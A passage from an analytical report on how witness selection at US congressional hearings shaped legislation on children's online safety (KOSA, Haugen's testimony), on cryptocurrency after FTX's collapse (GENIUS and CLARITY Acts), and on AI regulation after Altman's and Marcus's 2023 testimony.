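These answers were useful to a committee writing a bill, and an advocate who repeated the sponsors' arguments would not have given them. But with no other expert on the panel, nobody tested Haugen's remedies. She strongly favoured showing posts chronologically instead of ranking them by engagement. *Is the Kids Online Safety Act the 'Social Reckoning'* (Mackiewicz, 2026) describes a computer model, still under peer review, that estimates how this change would affect the quality of information about COVID-19. The estimated effect was modest on Facebook and Twitter, almost nil on Reddit and very large on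 TikTok. The model does not cover teenagers' mental health, but it suggests that her remedy might work better on some platforms than on Facebook, the one she knew best.

### Former staff in 2025

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, was the only witness at a hearing in April 2025. She said that the company had developed censorship tools for the Chinese government while trying to enter China, and had let advertisers reach teenagers who were feeling worthless or unhappy. Her evidence combined documents with her own account of meetings. Meta called her testimony divorced from reality and said it did not operate its services in China. Hawley, the chair, and his colleagues spent most of the hearing establishing what Meta had done and proposed few new rules.

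In September 2025 Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, who had studied users of Meta's virtual reality headsets, testified that the company had suppressed research on harm to children. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother in virtual reality. He said Meta had the recording of the interview deleted. Senators again focused on the problem, but Blackburn and Blumenthal also used the testimony to argue for their bill, the Kids Online Safety Act. A week later, parents testified to another Judiciary subcommittee about AI chatbots.

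The two researchers also said that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers became more involved in sensitive research and discouraged staff from collecting evidence of harm. If so, her testimony made the company less likely to study the problems that lawmakers wanted it to fix. Meta denied any general ban on such research and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects including youth safety since the start of 2022. But Meta could have approved that many studies and still blocked the most damaging ones.

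### The companies' objection

Companies have complained throughout that whistleblowers choose the worst documents and that hostile panels then exaggerate them. Davis told senators that Facebook's research on teenagers was "not a bombshell". Before she testified, the company released two of the studies and disputed how the *Wall Street Journal* had read them, saying some of the research had involved only 40 teenagers. On 11 of 12 problems, including loneliness and anxiety, more of the girls who had the problem said Instagram helped than said it made things worse. Body image was the exception, but the finding that Instagram made it worse for one girl in three covered only girls who already had body image problems.

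The Haugen hearing gives this objection some support. Ted Cruz said that 13 percent of British users and 6 percent of American users traced a desire to kill themselves to Instagram. In the original research, the percentages covered only teenagers who had reported suicidal thoughts, a much smaller group. Cruz asked Haugen whether this was accurate, and she said it matched the documents she had read. An executive or an independent statistician on the same panel could have corrected the mistake at once.

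Facebook had the complete research and could have published it. Luján had asked for the underlying data, without personal details. Haugen told Cruz that she could not say what the company's other studies contained because it had not released them. She accepted that a company needs some privacy to do research, and suggested giving it 12 to 18 months before it had to publish.

### The comparison with tobacco

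Critics were comparing social media with tobacco well before Haugen testified. In January 2018 Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, said that governments should regulate Facebook like a cigarette company. In September 2020 Tim Kendall, a former Facebook executive, told a House subcommittee that the company had taken "a page from Big Tobacco's playbook" to make its product addictive.

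Before Haugen spoke at her hearing, Blumenthal said that "Big Tech" now faced the same moment of truth as the tobacco companies had. As attorney general of Connecticut, he had helped to lead the states' lawsuit against those companies. Haugen then compared the two industries in her opening statement, and Markey, John Hickenlooper and Cynthia Lummis did the same.

Comparing social media to cigarettes made Facebook's research on its product's effects look like evidence of a cover-up, when such research might otherwise have seemed responsible. The comparison also presented a teenager's constant scrolling as addiction instead of a choice. It encouraged lawmakers to treat a social media feed as a product, like a cigarette, although the feed also carries speech that the US Constitution protects.

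Haugen used the tobacco comparison more specifically, to argue for access to data. Scientists could buy filter cigarettes and test the industry's claims about them, she said, but nobody outside Facebook could test its algorithms.

At another point Haugen took the comparison with smoking too far. Hickenlooper recalled a Facebook witness saying that eight in ten users felt the service made their lives better. Haugen replied that only about 10 percent of smokers get lung cancer, so it was shocking to dismiss the possibility that 20 percent of users had serious mental health problems. But users who do not say that Facebook improves their lives do not necessarily have serious mental health problems.

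The comparison with tobacco has also suggested a remedy, warning labels. In June 2024 Surgeon General Vivek Murthy called for them on social media, citing the evidence from tobacco labels, and Minnesota and California have since passed laws requiring them. But Ron Wyden, who had asked the tobacco executives about nicotine in 1994, was one of the three senators who voted against the Kids Online Safety Act in July 2024. He feared that officials could use the bill against services that offer encryption or anonymity, a risk that has no equivalent with cigarettes.

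### Haugen's ideas in later bills

Blumenthal and Blackburn introduced the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) on 16 February 2022, four months after leading Haugen's hearing. The table compares her views with the bill and its later versions.

| Idea | Haugen in October 2021 | KOSA |
|---|---|---|
| Access to platform data for researchers | Called it a critical starting point | In the 2022 bill; later removed |
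| New oversight agency | Supported | Not included; the FTC and states would enforce the bill |
| Liability for ranking decisions | Supported | Not included |
| Minimum age of 16 or 18 | Supported | Not included |
| Option to turn off personalised recommendations | Doubted that a choice would be enough | Included, with the most protective setting as the default |
| Duty of care | Did not mention it | In every Senate version; not in the 2026 House bill |

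A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. As introduced in the U.S. Senate, the *Kids Online Safety Act* (KOSA, 2022) would have required platforms to act in the "best interests" of users aged 16 or younger and to prevent or reduce harms such as eating disorders and addiction-like use. The British government had proposed a duty of care for online platforms in 2019, so Britain is a more likely source of the idea than the whistleblower Frances Haugen. The law firm Cooley's *Comprehensive online safety legislation comes to the US* (2026) describes KOSA as copying British, EU and Australian law.

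Haugen more likely influenced the provisions on access to data. When she testified, Blumenthal and Markey already had a bill on children's use of social media, which focused on banning particular features. KOSA added yearly independent audits and a section on independent research. According to Tech Policy Press' *Considering KOSA*, the bill would have let approved researchers use data from large platforms to study harm to minors.

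This idea could also have come from sources other than Haugen. The digital rights group CDT (2022) counted at least four bills or drafts on researchers' access to data within about a year, one of which a House member had introduced in May 2021. Before Haugen testified, Blumenthal had also said that he planned to pursue disclosure and independent reviews. She had already given Congress her documents by then, however, so any influence she had on the bill may have come through those earlier contacts rather than her testimony.

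The U.S. Congress' *Kids Online Safety Act* of 2023 came out of committee with the section on independent research, which contained Haugen's main remedy, struck out. The version that the Senate passed in 2024, which came closest to becoming law, instead directed the FTC to commission studies from the National Academy of Sciences.

### From the Senate vote to late 2026

On 15 February 2024, two weeks after the five executives testified, KOSA's sponsors announced that it had more than 60 supporters in the Senate. The hearing may have helped, but the sponsors had also just changed the bill. Several LGBTQ groups had feared that state attorneys general would use the duty of care to suppress material for gay and transgender teenagers. The new text let only the FTC enforce that duty, and the groups dropped their opposition. Bereaved parents were also lobbying senators in person. The Senate passed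 the bill 91 to 3 on 30 July 2024, but House leaders never held a vote on it.

Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee then wrote their own version. The committee approved it along party lines on 5 March 2026 as part of a package called the KIDS Act (Bloomberg Government, *Kids Online Safety Bills Hit Hurdles in Congress*, 2026). The full House passed the package on 29 June by 267 votes to 117 (Stanciuc, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*, 2026). On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved a new KOSA (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026).

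The two bills cover different harms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Kids Online Safety Act* (2026). The House bill requires "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" against violent threats, sexual exploitation, the sale of drugs and similar products, and financial deception. The Senate bill also covers eating disorders, suicidal behaviour, compulsive use, and some cases of depression and anxiety. The House list therefore omits the harm that senators had discussed most with Haugen, although the House bill would still limit features that encourage compulsive use.

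The duty of care in the Senate's bill has narrowed since 2022. It now applies to a platform's design features and covers depression and anxiety only when they have clinically diagnosable symptoms and are related to compulsive use. Some civil liberties groups still think it might violate the right to free speech.

Blumenthal called the revised House bill "dead in the Senate", according to MediaPost's *House Lawmakers Revise Kids Safety Bill* (2026). The full Senate had not voted on its own bill by 30 September 2026, so neither bill was law. Meanwhile, Meta could make its case without a hearing. A photograph in Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) shows Zuckerberg in the Capitol in March 2026 after a meeting in the office of Thune, by then the Senate majority leader.

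Congress did pass a narrower law, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Elliston Berry, a Texas teenager whose classmate had made fake nude images of her, testified at a field hearing that Cruz held in Dallas in June 2024. Cruz had introduced the bill about a week earlier, so her testimony was not the source of its main provisions. She may have helped build support for it, as Melania Trump's campaign did in 2025. The bill was also easier to pass because it dealt with one clearly defined harm. The House approved it by 409 votes to 2.

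### States and courts

States acted faster than Congress, but their laws often faced legal challenges. In 2022, California passed a law requiring online services to consider children's interests when designing their products. A federal judge blocked it the following year, after an industry group argued that it violated free speech rights. This helps explain why sponsors of the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) now emphasise design features instead of content.

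Lawsuits against companies have gone further. In November 2021, six weeks after Haugen testified, a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram's effects on young people. In October 2023, 41 states and the District of Columbia sued Meta. Haugen's documents gave the states useful evidence, but 44 attorneys general had already urged Facebook in May 2021 to abandon a planned Instagram for children.

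Mackiewicz reports that on 26 August 2026 Meta settled a case alleging that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict teenagers and had misled the public about the platforms' safety. Newsroom America, summarising a statement from Blackburn's office, puts the settlement at $17.1 billion. As with tobacco in 1998, the companies' critics won a large settlement in court while Congress was still debating a bill.

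## Crypto hearings before and after the collapse of FTX

FTX, one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had testified to Congress less than a year earlier. No committee planned the collapse, so comparing hearings before and after it can help show whether a scandal changes whom lawmakers invite and what legislation they write.

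House hearings from before and after FTX's collapse are hard to compare because Republicans won the majority there three days before the company filed for bankruptcy. Democrats kept the Senate, and the same chair led its Banking Committee before and after the collapse.

Much of the argument at these hearings was about two federal agencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates securities, which are investments such as shares, and requires the companies that sell them to disclose a lot of information. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) is far smaller and mainly oversees futures and similar contracts. Crypto companies deal in tokens, which are digital assets recorded on a shared ledger called a blockchain. Under the Supreme Court's Howey test, a token is generally a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect to profit from the efforts of others.

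### Six executives in December 2021

On 8 December 2021 the House Financial Services Committee heard Bankman-Fried and the heads of Circle, Bitfury, Paxos, the Stellar Development Foundation and Coinbase's US business. The panel included no critic of the industry, although Maxine Waters, the Democratic chair, was wary of crypto. According to the committee's printed record, *Digital Assets and the Future of Finance* (2022), Waters said she had organised the panel with the ranking member, Patrick McHenry, who thanked her for "a bipartisan panel".

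The executives wanted new rules written for crypto. Alesia Haas of Coinbase asked for a new framework under a single federal regulator. Charles Cascarilla of Paxos wanted companies to keep customers' assets separate from their own. Several witnesses discussed stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. Denelle Dixon of Stellar said issuers should hold full reserves and Congress should clarify that payment stablecoins are not securities.

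The executives disagreed on some points, as EY's *House Financial Services Committee questions CEOs on cryptocurrency risks and benefits* (2021) noted. Cascarilla, for example, would have accepted a state regulator instead of a federal one. But nobody on the panel argued that existing securities law covered most tokens, which was the view of the SEC's chair at the time, Gary Gensler. When Ann Wagner, a Republican, asked whether the SEC should give more guidance, Haas replied that existing law made it clear that blockchain tokens were not securities.

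Members still had some information about crypto's risks. The Democratic staff's advance memo, also titled *Digital Assets and the Future of Finance* (2021), counted about 55 SEC enforcement actions on digital assets since June 2019 and warned that the lack of an overall framework left investors open to fraud. Carolyn Maloney, a Democrat, asked Haas what would happen to customers after a hack, and Haas admitted that Coinbase's protections did not apply across the industry. McHenry, by contrast, compared crypto to the early internet and recalled a British law that had required someone to walk in front of cars with a red flag.

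The Digital Chamber, a crypto trade group, reported in *House Financial Services Hearing* (2021) that committee members had shown curiosity instead of the indignation many in the industry had expected. The group had spent several weeks meeting with members before the hearing, so the friendly reception may owe more to lobbying than to the testimony.

Bankman-Fried told the committee that FTX had put a lot of work into risk controls and monitored risk around the clock. A year later John Ray, who took over FTX in bankruptcy, told the same committee that it had no internal controls. A critic on the 2021 panel could not have inspected FTX's accounts and probably would not have exposed the lack of controls, but could have asked who had checked the accounts.

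### Critics before and after the bankruptcy

Congress was inviting critics of crypto before FTX collapsed. Three weeks before the six executives testified, the Joint Economic Committee heard Alexis Goldstein of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against concentrated corporate power. SIFMA's *Joint Economic Committee Crypto Hearing* (2021) lists her alongside two academics and the research director of Coin Center, a group that supports crypto. On 14 December 2021 the Senate Banking Committee heard Goldstein again, along with Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, an executive from Circle and a financial lawyer.

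Exactly a year later, after FTX's collapse, the committee again heard four witnesses, two of them critics. Sherrod Brown, a Democrat, chaired both hearings. The collapse changed the subject from how stablecoins worked to why a large company had failed, but in this small comparison it did not change the balance of the panel.

The House had held its own hearing the day before, on 13 December 2022. Bankman-Fried was expected to testify, but police in the Bahamas arrested him the previous evening, so Ray was the only witness. SIFMA's *HFSC FTX Hearing* (2022) reports that members of both parties blamed the SEC for failing to protect customers and agreed that Congress should regulate crypto.

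Brown and the ranking member, Pat Toomey, had been ready to subpoena Bankman-Fried for the Senate hearing. PYMNTS's *Senate FTX Crypto Hearing Pits Blockchain Promoters Against Skeptics* puts Allen and the actor Ben McKenzie, who was co-writing a book on crypto fraud, on the skeptics' side. Kevin O'Leary, an investor and television personality, and Jennifer Schulp of the Cato Institute were on the other. *Star-studded Senate hearing illustrates massive divide over crypto in D.C* (Schwartz, 2022) also described two opposing sides. Brown's staff probably invited the two critics and Toomey's the other two, though the printed record does not show who invited them.

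O'Leary was an unusual witness for the industry because FTX had paid him about $15 million to promote the exchange. He volunteered this in his opening statement and said he had lost the money he kept there. He compared FTX's collapse to Enron's, which had not ended energy trading, and wanted Congress to start with a stablecoin law. Schulp proposed that exchanges register with the CFTC or the SEC depending on what they traded. She wanted lighter treatment for decentralised finance, in which software replaces the company in the middle.

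Allen argued that the fraud had grown so large because companies can create crypto assets "out of thin air" and use them as collateral. She described a ban as the most straightforward way to protect investors. If Congress did not want one, she recommended enforcing existing securities law and keeping banks away from crypto so its losses could not spread. She also urged senators to reject a bill endorsed by Bankman-Fried that would have given the CFTC more power. McKenzie said every token he knew of easily met the Howey test, and called the industry the largest Ponzi scheme in history.

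According to the Senate Banking Committee's *Crypto Crash* (2023), Brown asked all four witnesses whether other crypto companies had the same kinds of problems as FTX. Allen said yes, O'Leary said yes for unregulated ones, Schulp said "most likely" and McKenzie called the misconduct "endemic". But their agreement did not lead to a common remedy. Toomey blamed the people who had run FTX and said that "the code committed no crime", while Allen thought the assets themselves had made the fraud easier.

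### Hearings from 2023 to 2025

The panel table includes five later hearings on stablecoins and market structure (the rules for who may sell and trade tokens and which agency oversees them).

| Date and committee | Witnesses and their types | Type diversity | Remedies proposed | Federal legislation in the next twelve months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2021, House Financial Services | Five company executives; the head of a crypto nonprofit | 0.28 | New framework; one federal regulator; reserves for stablecoins | Several bills introduced; none passed |
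| 14 December 2021, Senate Banking | An executive; a lawyer; a professor; a think tank analyst | 0.63 | Federal rules for stablecoins; tighter limits on them | Several bills introduced; none passed |
| 13 December 2022, House Financial Services | John Ray of FTX (executive) | 0 | None; he described the collapse | House committees approved two crypto bills |
| 14 December 2022, Senate Banking | A professor; a think tank analyst; an investor; an actor | 0.63 | A ban; enforcement of securities law; separation from banks; a stablecoin law; a split between two agencies | House committees approved two crypto bills |
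| 14 February 2023, Senate Banking | Two academics; a trade association official | 0.44 | SEC authority over crypto; supervised self-regulation by exchanges | House committees approved two crypto bills |
| 19 April 2023, House subcommittee | An executive; a trade association official; an academic; a state regulator; a consumer advocate | 0.80 | Federal stablecoin law; a role for states; consumer protection | House committees approved two crypto bills |
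| 26 February 2025, Senate subcommittee | Two executives; a lawyer; an academic | 0.63 | A stablecoin law; rules for other tokens | GENIUS Act became law; House passed CLARITY Act |
| 11 March 2025, House Financial Services | Three executives; a lawyer; a think tank fellow | 0.56 | A stablecoin law; safeguards against illicit finance | GENIUS Act became law; House passed CLARITY Act |
| 9 July 2025, Senate Banking | Three executives; a trade association official; two academics | 0.61 | A market structure law; limits on officials' crypto interests | GENIUS Act became law; House passed CLARITY Act; Senate committee approved it |

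The type diversity score is a little misleading for the six executives who testified in December 2021. It is 0.28 because Stellar's foundation is a nonprofit, although the foundation doesn't add a different interest. If the foundation counted as industry, the score would be 0.

The five hearings from 2023 onwards had 23 witnesses. Twelve came from companies or their trade associations, six from universities, two from law firms and one from a think tank. The other two were a state regulator and a consumer advocate, Delicia Hand of Consumer Reports. These are prominent hearings, not a full count. Consumers had very little direct representation at them, even though millions of people had lost access to money at FTX.

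The official witness lists do not show which party invited each critic, but it is fairly easy to guess. In February 2023 Brown's Democrats probably invited Lee Reiners of Duke University, who wanted the SEC to oversee all crypto. In April the House Democrats, by then in the minority, probably chose Hand. In 2025, when Republicans chaired every committee, Democrats probably invited Timothy Massad, a former CFTC chair now at Harvard, who testified twice; Carole House, a former White House official at the Atlantic Council; and Richard Painter, a law professor and former government ethics lawyer.

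The critics of 2025 were also milder. Massad and House wanted stronger versions of the new rules, whereas Allen had questioned whether crypto needed new rules at all. By 2025, the panels had mostly stopped discussing the option of leaving existing securities law in place. Perhaps Democrats expected a bill to pass and chose witnesses who could improve it.

Democrats could also object by withholding consent for a joint hearing. In May 2025 two House committees planned one on market structure, but they needed every member's consent to hold it. Waters withheld hers because of President Trump's crypto businesses. Republicans held an informal roundtable instead, and Waters led a separate meeting with other speakers.

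### What became law and what did not

The House passed its first large market structure bill, the Financial Innovation and Technology for the 21st Century Act (FIT21), on 22 May 2024 by 279 votes to 136, with 71 Democrats in favour. The bill would have divided oversight between the SEC and the CFTC, but Brown's committee never took it up.

The GENIUS Act, which covers only stablecoins, failed a procedural vote in the Senate by 48 to 49 in May 2025, partly because Democrats objected that it did not address the Trump family's stablecoin interests, according to Roll Call's *Senate stablecoin bill trips on cloture vote* (2025). After further negotiations, the Senate voted 66 to 32 later that month to debate the bill and passed it 68 to 30 in June, according to the Senate Periodical Press Gallery. Trump signed it on 18 July 2025.

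A day earlier the House had passed the CLARITY Act, a successor to FIT21, by 294 to 134. In May 2026 the Senate Banking Committee approved its own version by 15 to 9 and adopted a compromise on decentralised finance by 18 to 6 (Unchained, *Clarity Act Clears Senate Banking Committee in Bipartisan 15-9 Vote*). But on 15 September the bill got 49 of the 60 votes it needed to reach debate. All Democrats and four Republicans voted against it (CBS News, *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill*, 2026). One of the four, Thom Tillis, switched to "no" so that Republicans could ask for another vote later (The Contrarian, *CLARITY Act Fails in the Senate*, 2026).

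The next table compares what witnesses asked for with these texts.

| Proposal | Who made it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Treat all tokens as securities | Allen, McKenzie | Rejected in all three bills |
| Keep banks away from crypto | Allen | Rejected; the GENIUS Act lets banks' subsidiaries issue stablecoins |
| No government insurance for crypto | Allen | Kept for stablecoins in the GENIUS Act |
| Declare that payment stablecoins are not securities | Dixon | In the GENIUS Act |
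| Keep customers' assets separate | Cascarilla | In FIT21 and the CLARITY Act |
| One federal regulator for digital assets | Haas | Rejected; FIT21 and the CLARITY Act use two |
| Divide tokens between the SEC and CFTC | Schulp | In FIT21 and the CLARITY Act |

Lawmakers did not adopt the critics' main proposals. Congress Docket's *Motion to Invoke Cloture on the Motion to Proceed to S. 1582* (2025) reproduces an official summary of the GENIUS Act, in which subsidiaries of insured banks are the first group allowed to issue stablecoins. The CLARITY Act would let a token move from the SEC's oversight to the CFTC's once its blockchain qualified as "mature", according to *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, a summary on the legislation-tracking site Amendment. Allen had warned about something similar, fearing that a certification system would let companies keep creating tokens without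 limit.

A weaker form of separation between banks and crypto survived, but banks wanted it too. The GENIUS Act bars stablecoin issuers from paying interest, which makes stablecoins less attractive as a replacement for bank deposits. *Senate Adjourns Without Clarity Act Vote* (Ostroff and Sommerfield, 2026) reported that bankers later asked senators to use the CLARITY Act to stop other crypto companies from paying interest instead. Allen wanted to protect the financial system from crypto, while the banks also wanted to protect their own deposits. By September 2026 the main fights over crypto were about its involvement with banks, according to PYMNTS's *Senate Clarity Act Vote Tees Up Crypto Collision With Traditional Finance* (2026). No bank trade association testified at any hearing in the panel table, so banks evidently did not need to testify for legislators to hear their views.

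The industry's successes are also weak evidence that testimony has influence. Coinbase had published its framework before Haas presented it, and a group of federal regulators had already recommended a stablecoin law in November 2021. Toomey and two other senators had stablecoin proposals before O'Leary recommended starting with stablecoins. Cascarilla's request to separate customers' assets looked much more urgent after the collapse of FTX, whose sister company had used customers' money, and the scandal probably did more than any witness to advance that request.

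Critics may have had more success blocking a bill. In July 2025, Painter told senators that officials should not profit from an industry they regulate, and a dispute over that issue helped stop the CLARITY Act. But Democrats had made the same complaint about the GENIUS Act two months before he testified, so he reinforced an objection they already had.

### Money, elections and regulators

Crypto companies spent heavily on elections during these years. Fairshake, a campaign fund financed mostly by Coinbase, Ripple and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $130 million with its allied groups on the 2024 congressional races. About $40 million of this went into the Ohio race that Brown, a committee chair, lost, and the advertisements seldom mentioned crypto. His defeat gave other members a stronger reason to support the industry than any witness could.

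The timing supports only part of this explanation. House committees approved FIT21 in July 2023, before Fairshake had spent much. By the time 71 Democrats voted for the bill in May 2024, Fairshake had spent about $10 million against Katie Porter, a Democrat running for the Senate in California. The influence of campaign money was also limited. Crypto campaign funds were spending again by May 2026, according to Coin Insider's *Senate Banking Committee Advances Clarity Act 15-9 in Bipartisan Vote*. Two Democrats backed the CLARITY Act in committee that month, but in September no Democrat voted to advance it.

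After the 2024 election, Tim Scott, a Republican who supported crypto legislation, replaced Brown as chair and took over inviting witnesses. His committee approved the GENIUS Act within three months. The change in control probably led to both the panels and the laws becoming friendlier to crypto. But the GENIUS Act needed Democratic votes to pass the Senate, so the new majority is not a complete explanation.

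Regulators changed as well. The critics' main remedy was enforcing securities law, which required a willing SEC but no new statute. In June 2023, Gensler's SEC sued Coinbase and Binance, the two best-known exchanges. Under Trump, the agency dropped the Coinbase case in February 2025, and NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) notes that the SEC's new chair, Paul Atkins, used to advise the industry. Allen's approach was therefore government policy for a while, although Congress never adopted it. It ended because of a presidential election, not because lawmakers had heard better arguments against it. The reversal also gave companies a reason to want a permanent law, since the next president could change policy again.

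Of these explanations, the change of chair and president best fits the timing of the GENIUS Act, and campaign money probably helped win Democratic support. The choice of witnesses may have affected which objections members heard, but the bills would probably look much the same even if Allen had testified in 2025.

The CLARITY Act was still stalled in mid-November 2026, when Daodu's *Will the CLARITY Act Pass Before the New Congress Takes Over* (2026) reported that Senator Cynthia Lummis was defending it against Democratic criticism. Bulusu's *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (2026) cited an industry study that found progress before 3 January 2027 possible but unlikely. One crypto executive expected no movement until 2028 (EconoTimes, *Chalom Expects CLARITY Act to Remain Stalled Until 2028*, 2026). After 3 January, the bill's supporters will have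 to reintroduce it in a Senate where Democrats will chair the Banking Committee and choose most of its witnesses.

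## AI hearings: executives beside academics, and executives without critics

Sam Altman has testified to the Senate about AI both with and without a critic beside him. In May 2023, sitting next to Gary Marcus, he suggested that the government license the most powerful models. Two years later, on a panel of four executives, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". The missing critic is one possible reason for the difference, but by then there was also a new president and a different committee, and OpenAI had far more to lose from a strict rule.

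Congress held hearings on AI well before ChatGPT. In June 2019 the House Science Committee put Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, on a panel with two critics of the industry, Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini. Whittaker was from the AI Now Institute, a research group, and Buolamwini had found that commercial face analysis software made the most mistakes on women with darker skin. The committee later wrote the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, which coordinated federal research and standards but placed no restrictions on companies.

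### What the three witnesses proposed in May 2023

John Kennedy asked Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM which rules to adopt, and each gave a different list. The table combines those lists with their other answers, as summarised by the law firm Akin Gump (2023).

| | Altman | Montgomery | Marcus |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to regulate | Models above a threshold of capability | Uses of AI, with stricter rules for riskier ones | AI systems, both before and after wide release |
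| Licences | Yes | No | Yes |
| New agency | Yes | Not necessary | Yes, at cabinet level |
| Main safeguards | Safety standards and independent audits | Impact assessments; disclosure of training data and performance | A safety review like the one for new drugs; access for independent scientists; power to recall products |
| Other countries | Standards with global effect | The EU's risk-based approach makes sense | A neutral global research body |

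The main disagreement was between the two companies. Altman and Marcus, the industry's critic, both wanted licences and a new agency, while Montgomery thought waiting for an agency would delay rules for risks people already faced.

Altman and Marcus had different kinds of licence in mind. Altman wanted licences only for systems above a threshold, defined by computing power or, as he preferred, by abilities such as manipulating people's beliefs or designing new biological agents. He wanted to spare smaller companies and open-source developers. Marcus wanted developers to show that a system's benefits outweighed its harms. Although he supported licensing, he warned senators that a weak agency could appear to act while mostly keeping small competitors out.

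All three agreed that Congress should not repeat the mistakes of Section 230, a 1996 law that largely protects online platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. They also broadly supported more transparency about how AI systems work.

Marcus got Altman to say more about his fears than he had at first. Richard Blumenthal had said that his own worst fear was the loss of jobs, and Altman had answered that he expected new jobs to replace the old ones. Marcus told the senators that Altman had not named his own worst fear and urged them to find out what it was. Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". An executive testifying alone could have discussed only employment.

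But Marcus also made Altman more believable. He told senators that Altman's sincerity about these fears was obvious to someone sitting beside him. In a *Guardian* essay in August 2024, Marcus wrote that Altman had probably played him and the Senate. One of his complaints was that Altman had told Kennedy he had no equity in OpenAI, without mentioning an indirect stake through Y Combinator, the start-up investor he used to run. Marcus could not have corrected this at the hearing if he did not know about the stake, and no Senate rule required Altman to disclose it.

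### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

On 8 September 2023, Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a one-page framework for AI legislation. The table compares the framework's main parts with the May hearing.

| Part of the framework | Witnesses who supported something similar in May | What senators had already said or done |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for powerful general models and for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Altman and Marcus for powerful models; Montgomery wanted rules, but not licences, for high-risk uses | Blumenthal had suggested restrictions or bans for extreme risks, but not licences |
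| An independent oversight body | Altman and Marcus | Peter Welch had introduced a bill for a digital commission in 2022 |
| Testing before release | Altman and Marcus | Blumenthal asked for it in his opening statement |
| Disclosure of training data, accuracy and limitations | Marcus and Montgomery | Blumenthal asked for transparency in his opening statement |
| A right to sue, with no protection from Section 230 | All three criticised Section 230 as a model | Hawley proposed lawsuits during the hearing |
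| Export controls on advanced AI | None | Blumenthal noted that national security had received little attention |

Licensing is the idea most likely to have come from the witnesses. Altman raised it before any senator did that day, and it became the first item in the framework. Hawley also changed his position. In May he said that agencies usually end up serving the companies they regulate, and asked why Congress should not simply let people sue. Four months later he endorsed both an oversight body and a right to sue. The witnesses may have persuaded him, or he may have accepted Blumenthal's agency in exchange for Blumenthal's support on lawsuits.

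The framework left out Marcus's proposals for a global research body and for safety research funding. It also did not adopt Montgomery's main argument, that Congress should regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

The framework never became law. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a narrower bill, S. 2938, that would require developers to submit advanced models to a Department of Energy evaluation programme before release. A year later they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

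### Leach's study of six hearings

The May 2023 hearing was the first of six that the subcommittee held on AI before the end of 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed all of them, about 15 hours of testimony from 21 witnesses. Leach sorted passages of one to six lines into themes and identified three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators took up:

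- AI will bring tremendous benefits. Altman hoped that future systems would help to cure cancer and address climate change, and said that current ones could not. Two months later Blumenthal listed curing cancer and stopping climate change among AI's "enormously productive uses", without the qualification.
- AI is inevitable. William Dally, the chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that the AI genie was "already out of the bottle". Cory Booker, a Democratic senator, used the same image. Blumenthal said he did not expect a pause in AI development to happen, and compared the industry to a gold rush.
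- American companies' AI serves American values. Leach calls this belief AI nationalism. Rijul Gupta, the head of a company that detects fake media, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. Chris Coons wanted to promote AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

Leach argues that these beliefs made strict regulation seem impossible or un-American, and drew attention away from existing harms such as discrimination and pollution.

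The quotations show that senators and executives shared these beliefs, but not that the senators got them from the executives. Leach quotes Dally before Booker, although Booker spoke in May 2023 and Dally in September. Leach also cites Dick Durbin's praise for AI's "enormous" potential, but Akin Gump places that remark in Durbin's opening statement, before any witness had spoken. Blumenthal could have gotten his remark about cancer from Altman, since he had heard Altman's version in May.

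Leach also overstates how much the belief in inevitability limited what people would consider. The study presents Altman and Blumenthal as unwilling to consider regulation that would slow AI's development or limit the companies' power. Yet Altman proposed licences that the government could withdraw, and Blumenthal put licences in his framework. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor, attacked the belief directly at the September 2023 hearing, saying that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails fail to ask whether some AI systems should exist at all.

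How dominant the industry was depends on how one counts. The text of the study puts industry at "ten of sixteen participants", but its appendix lists 21 people:

| Leach's category | Witnesses |
|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 |
| Technology industry combined with academia or AI ethics research | 3 |
| Formerly in the technology industry | 2 |
| News and broadcasting companies or their trade groups | 3 |
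| Academia only | 3 |
| Academia, formerly civil society | 1 |
| Government | 1 |

Current industry witnesses make up 38% of the total, or 52% with the three mixed cases. Adding the two former insiders raises the figure to 62%, about the same proportion as ten of sixteen. But this broad count includes some of the people who challenged the industry most. The mixed group includes Marcus, whom the subcommittee heard as a critic, and Margaret Mitchell, a researcher who used to work on AI ethics at Google, and the former insiders were also critics.

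Leach was the only coder, and another reader might have found different themes in the same 15 hours. Leach also did not report how often witnesses expressed each belief or argued against it, and is openly critical of the industry, treating many of its claims as hype. The study's account of what AI can do is out of date, but its comparison of witnesses' words with senators' words does not depend on that account.

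### Other committees asked other questions

A different committee's hearing provides another test of whether witnesses supplied these beliefs. On 22 June 2023 the House Science Committee heard from Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a think tank; Clement Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models; an investor; and two researchers.

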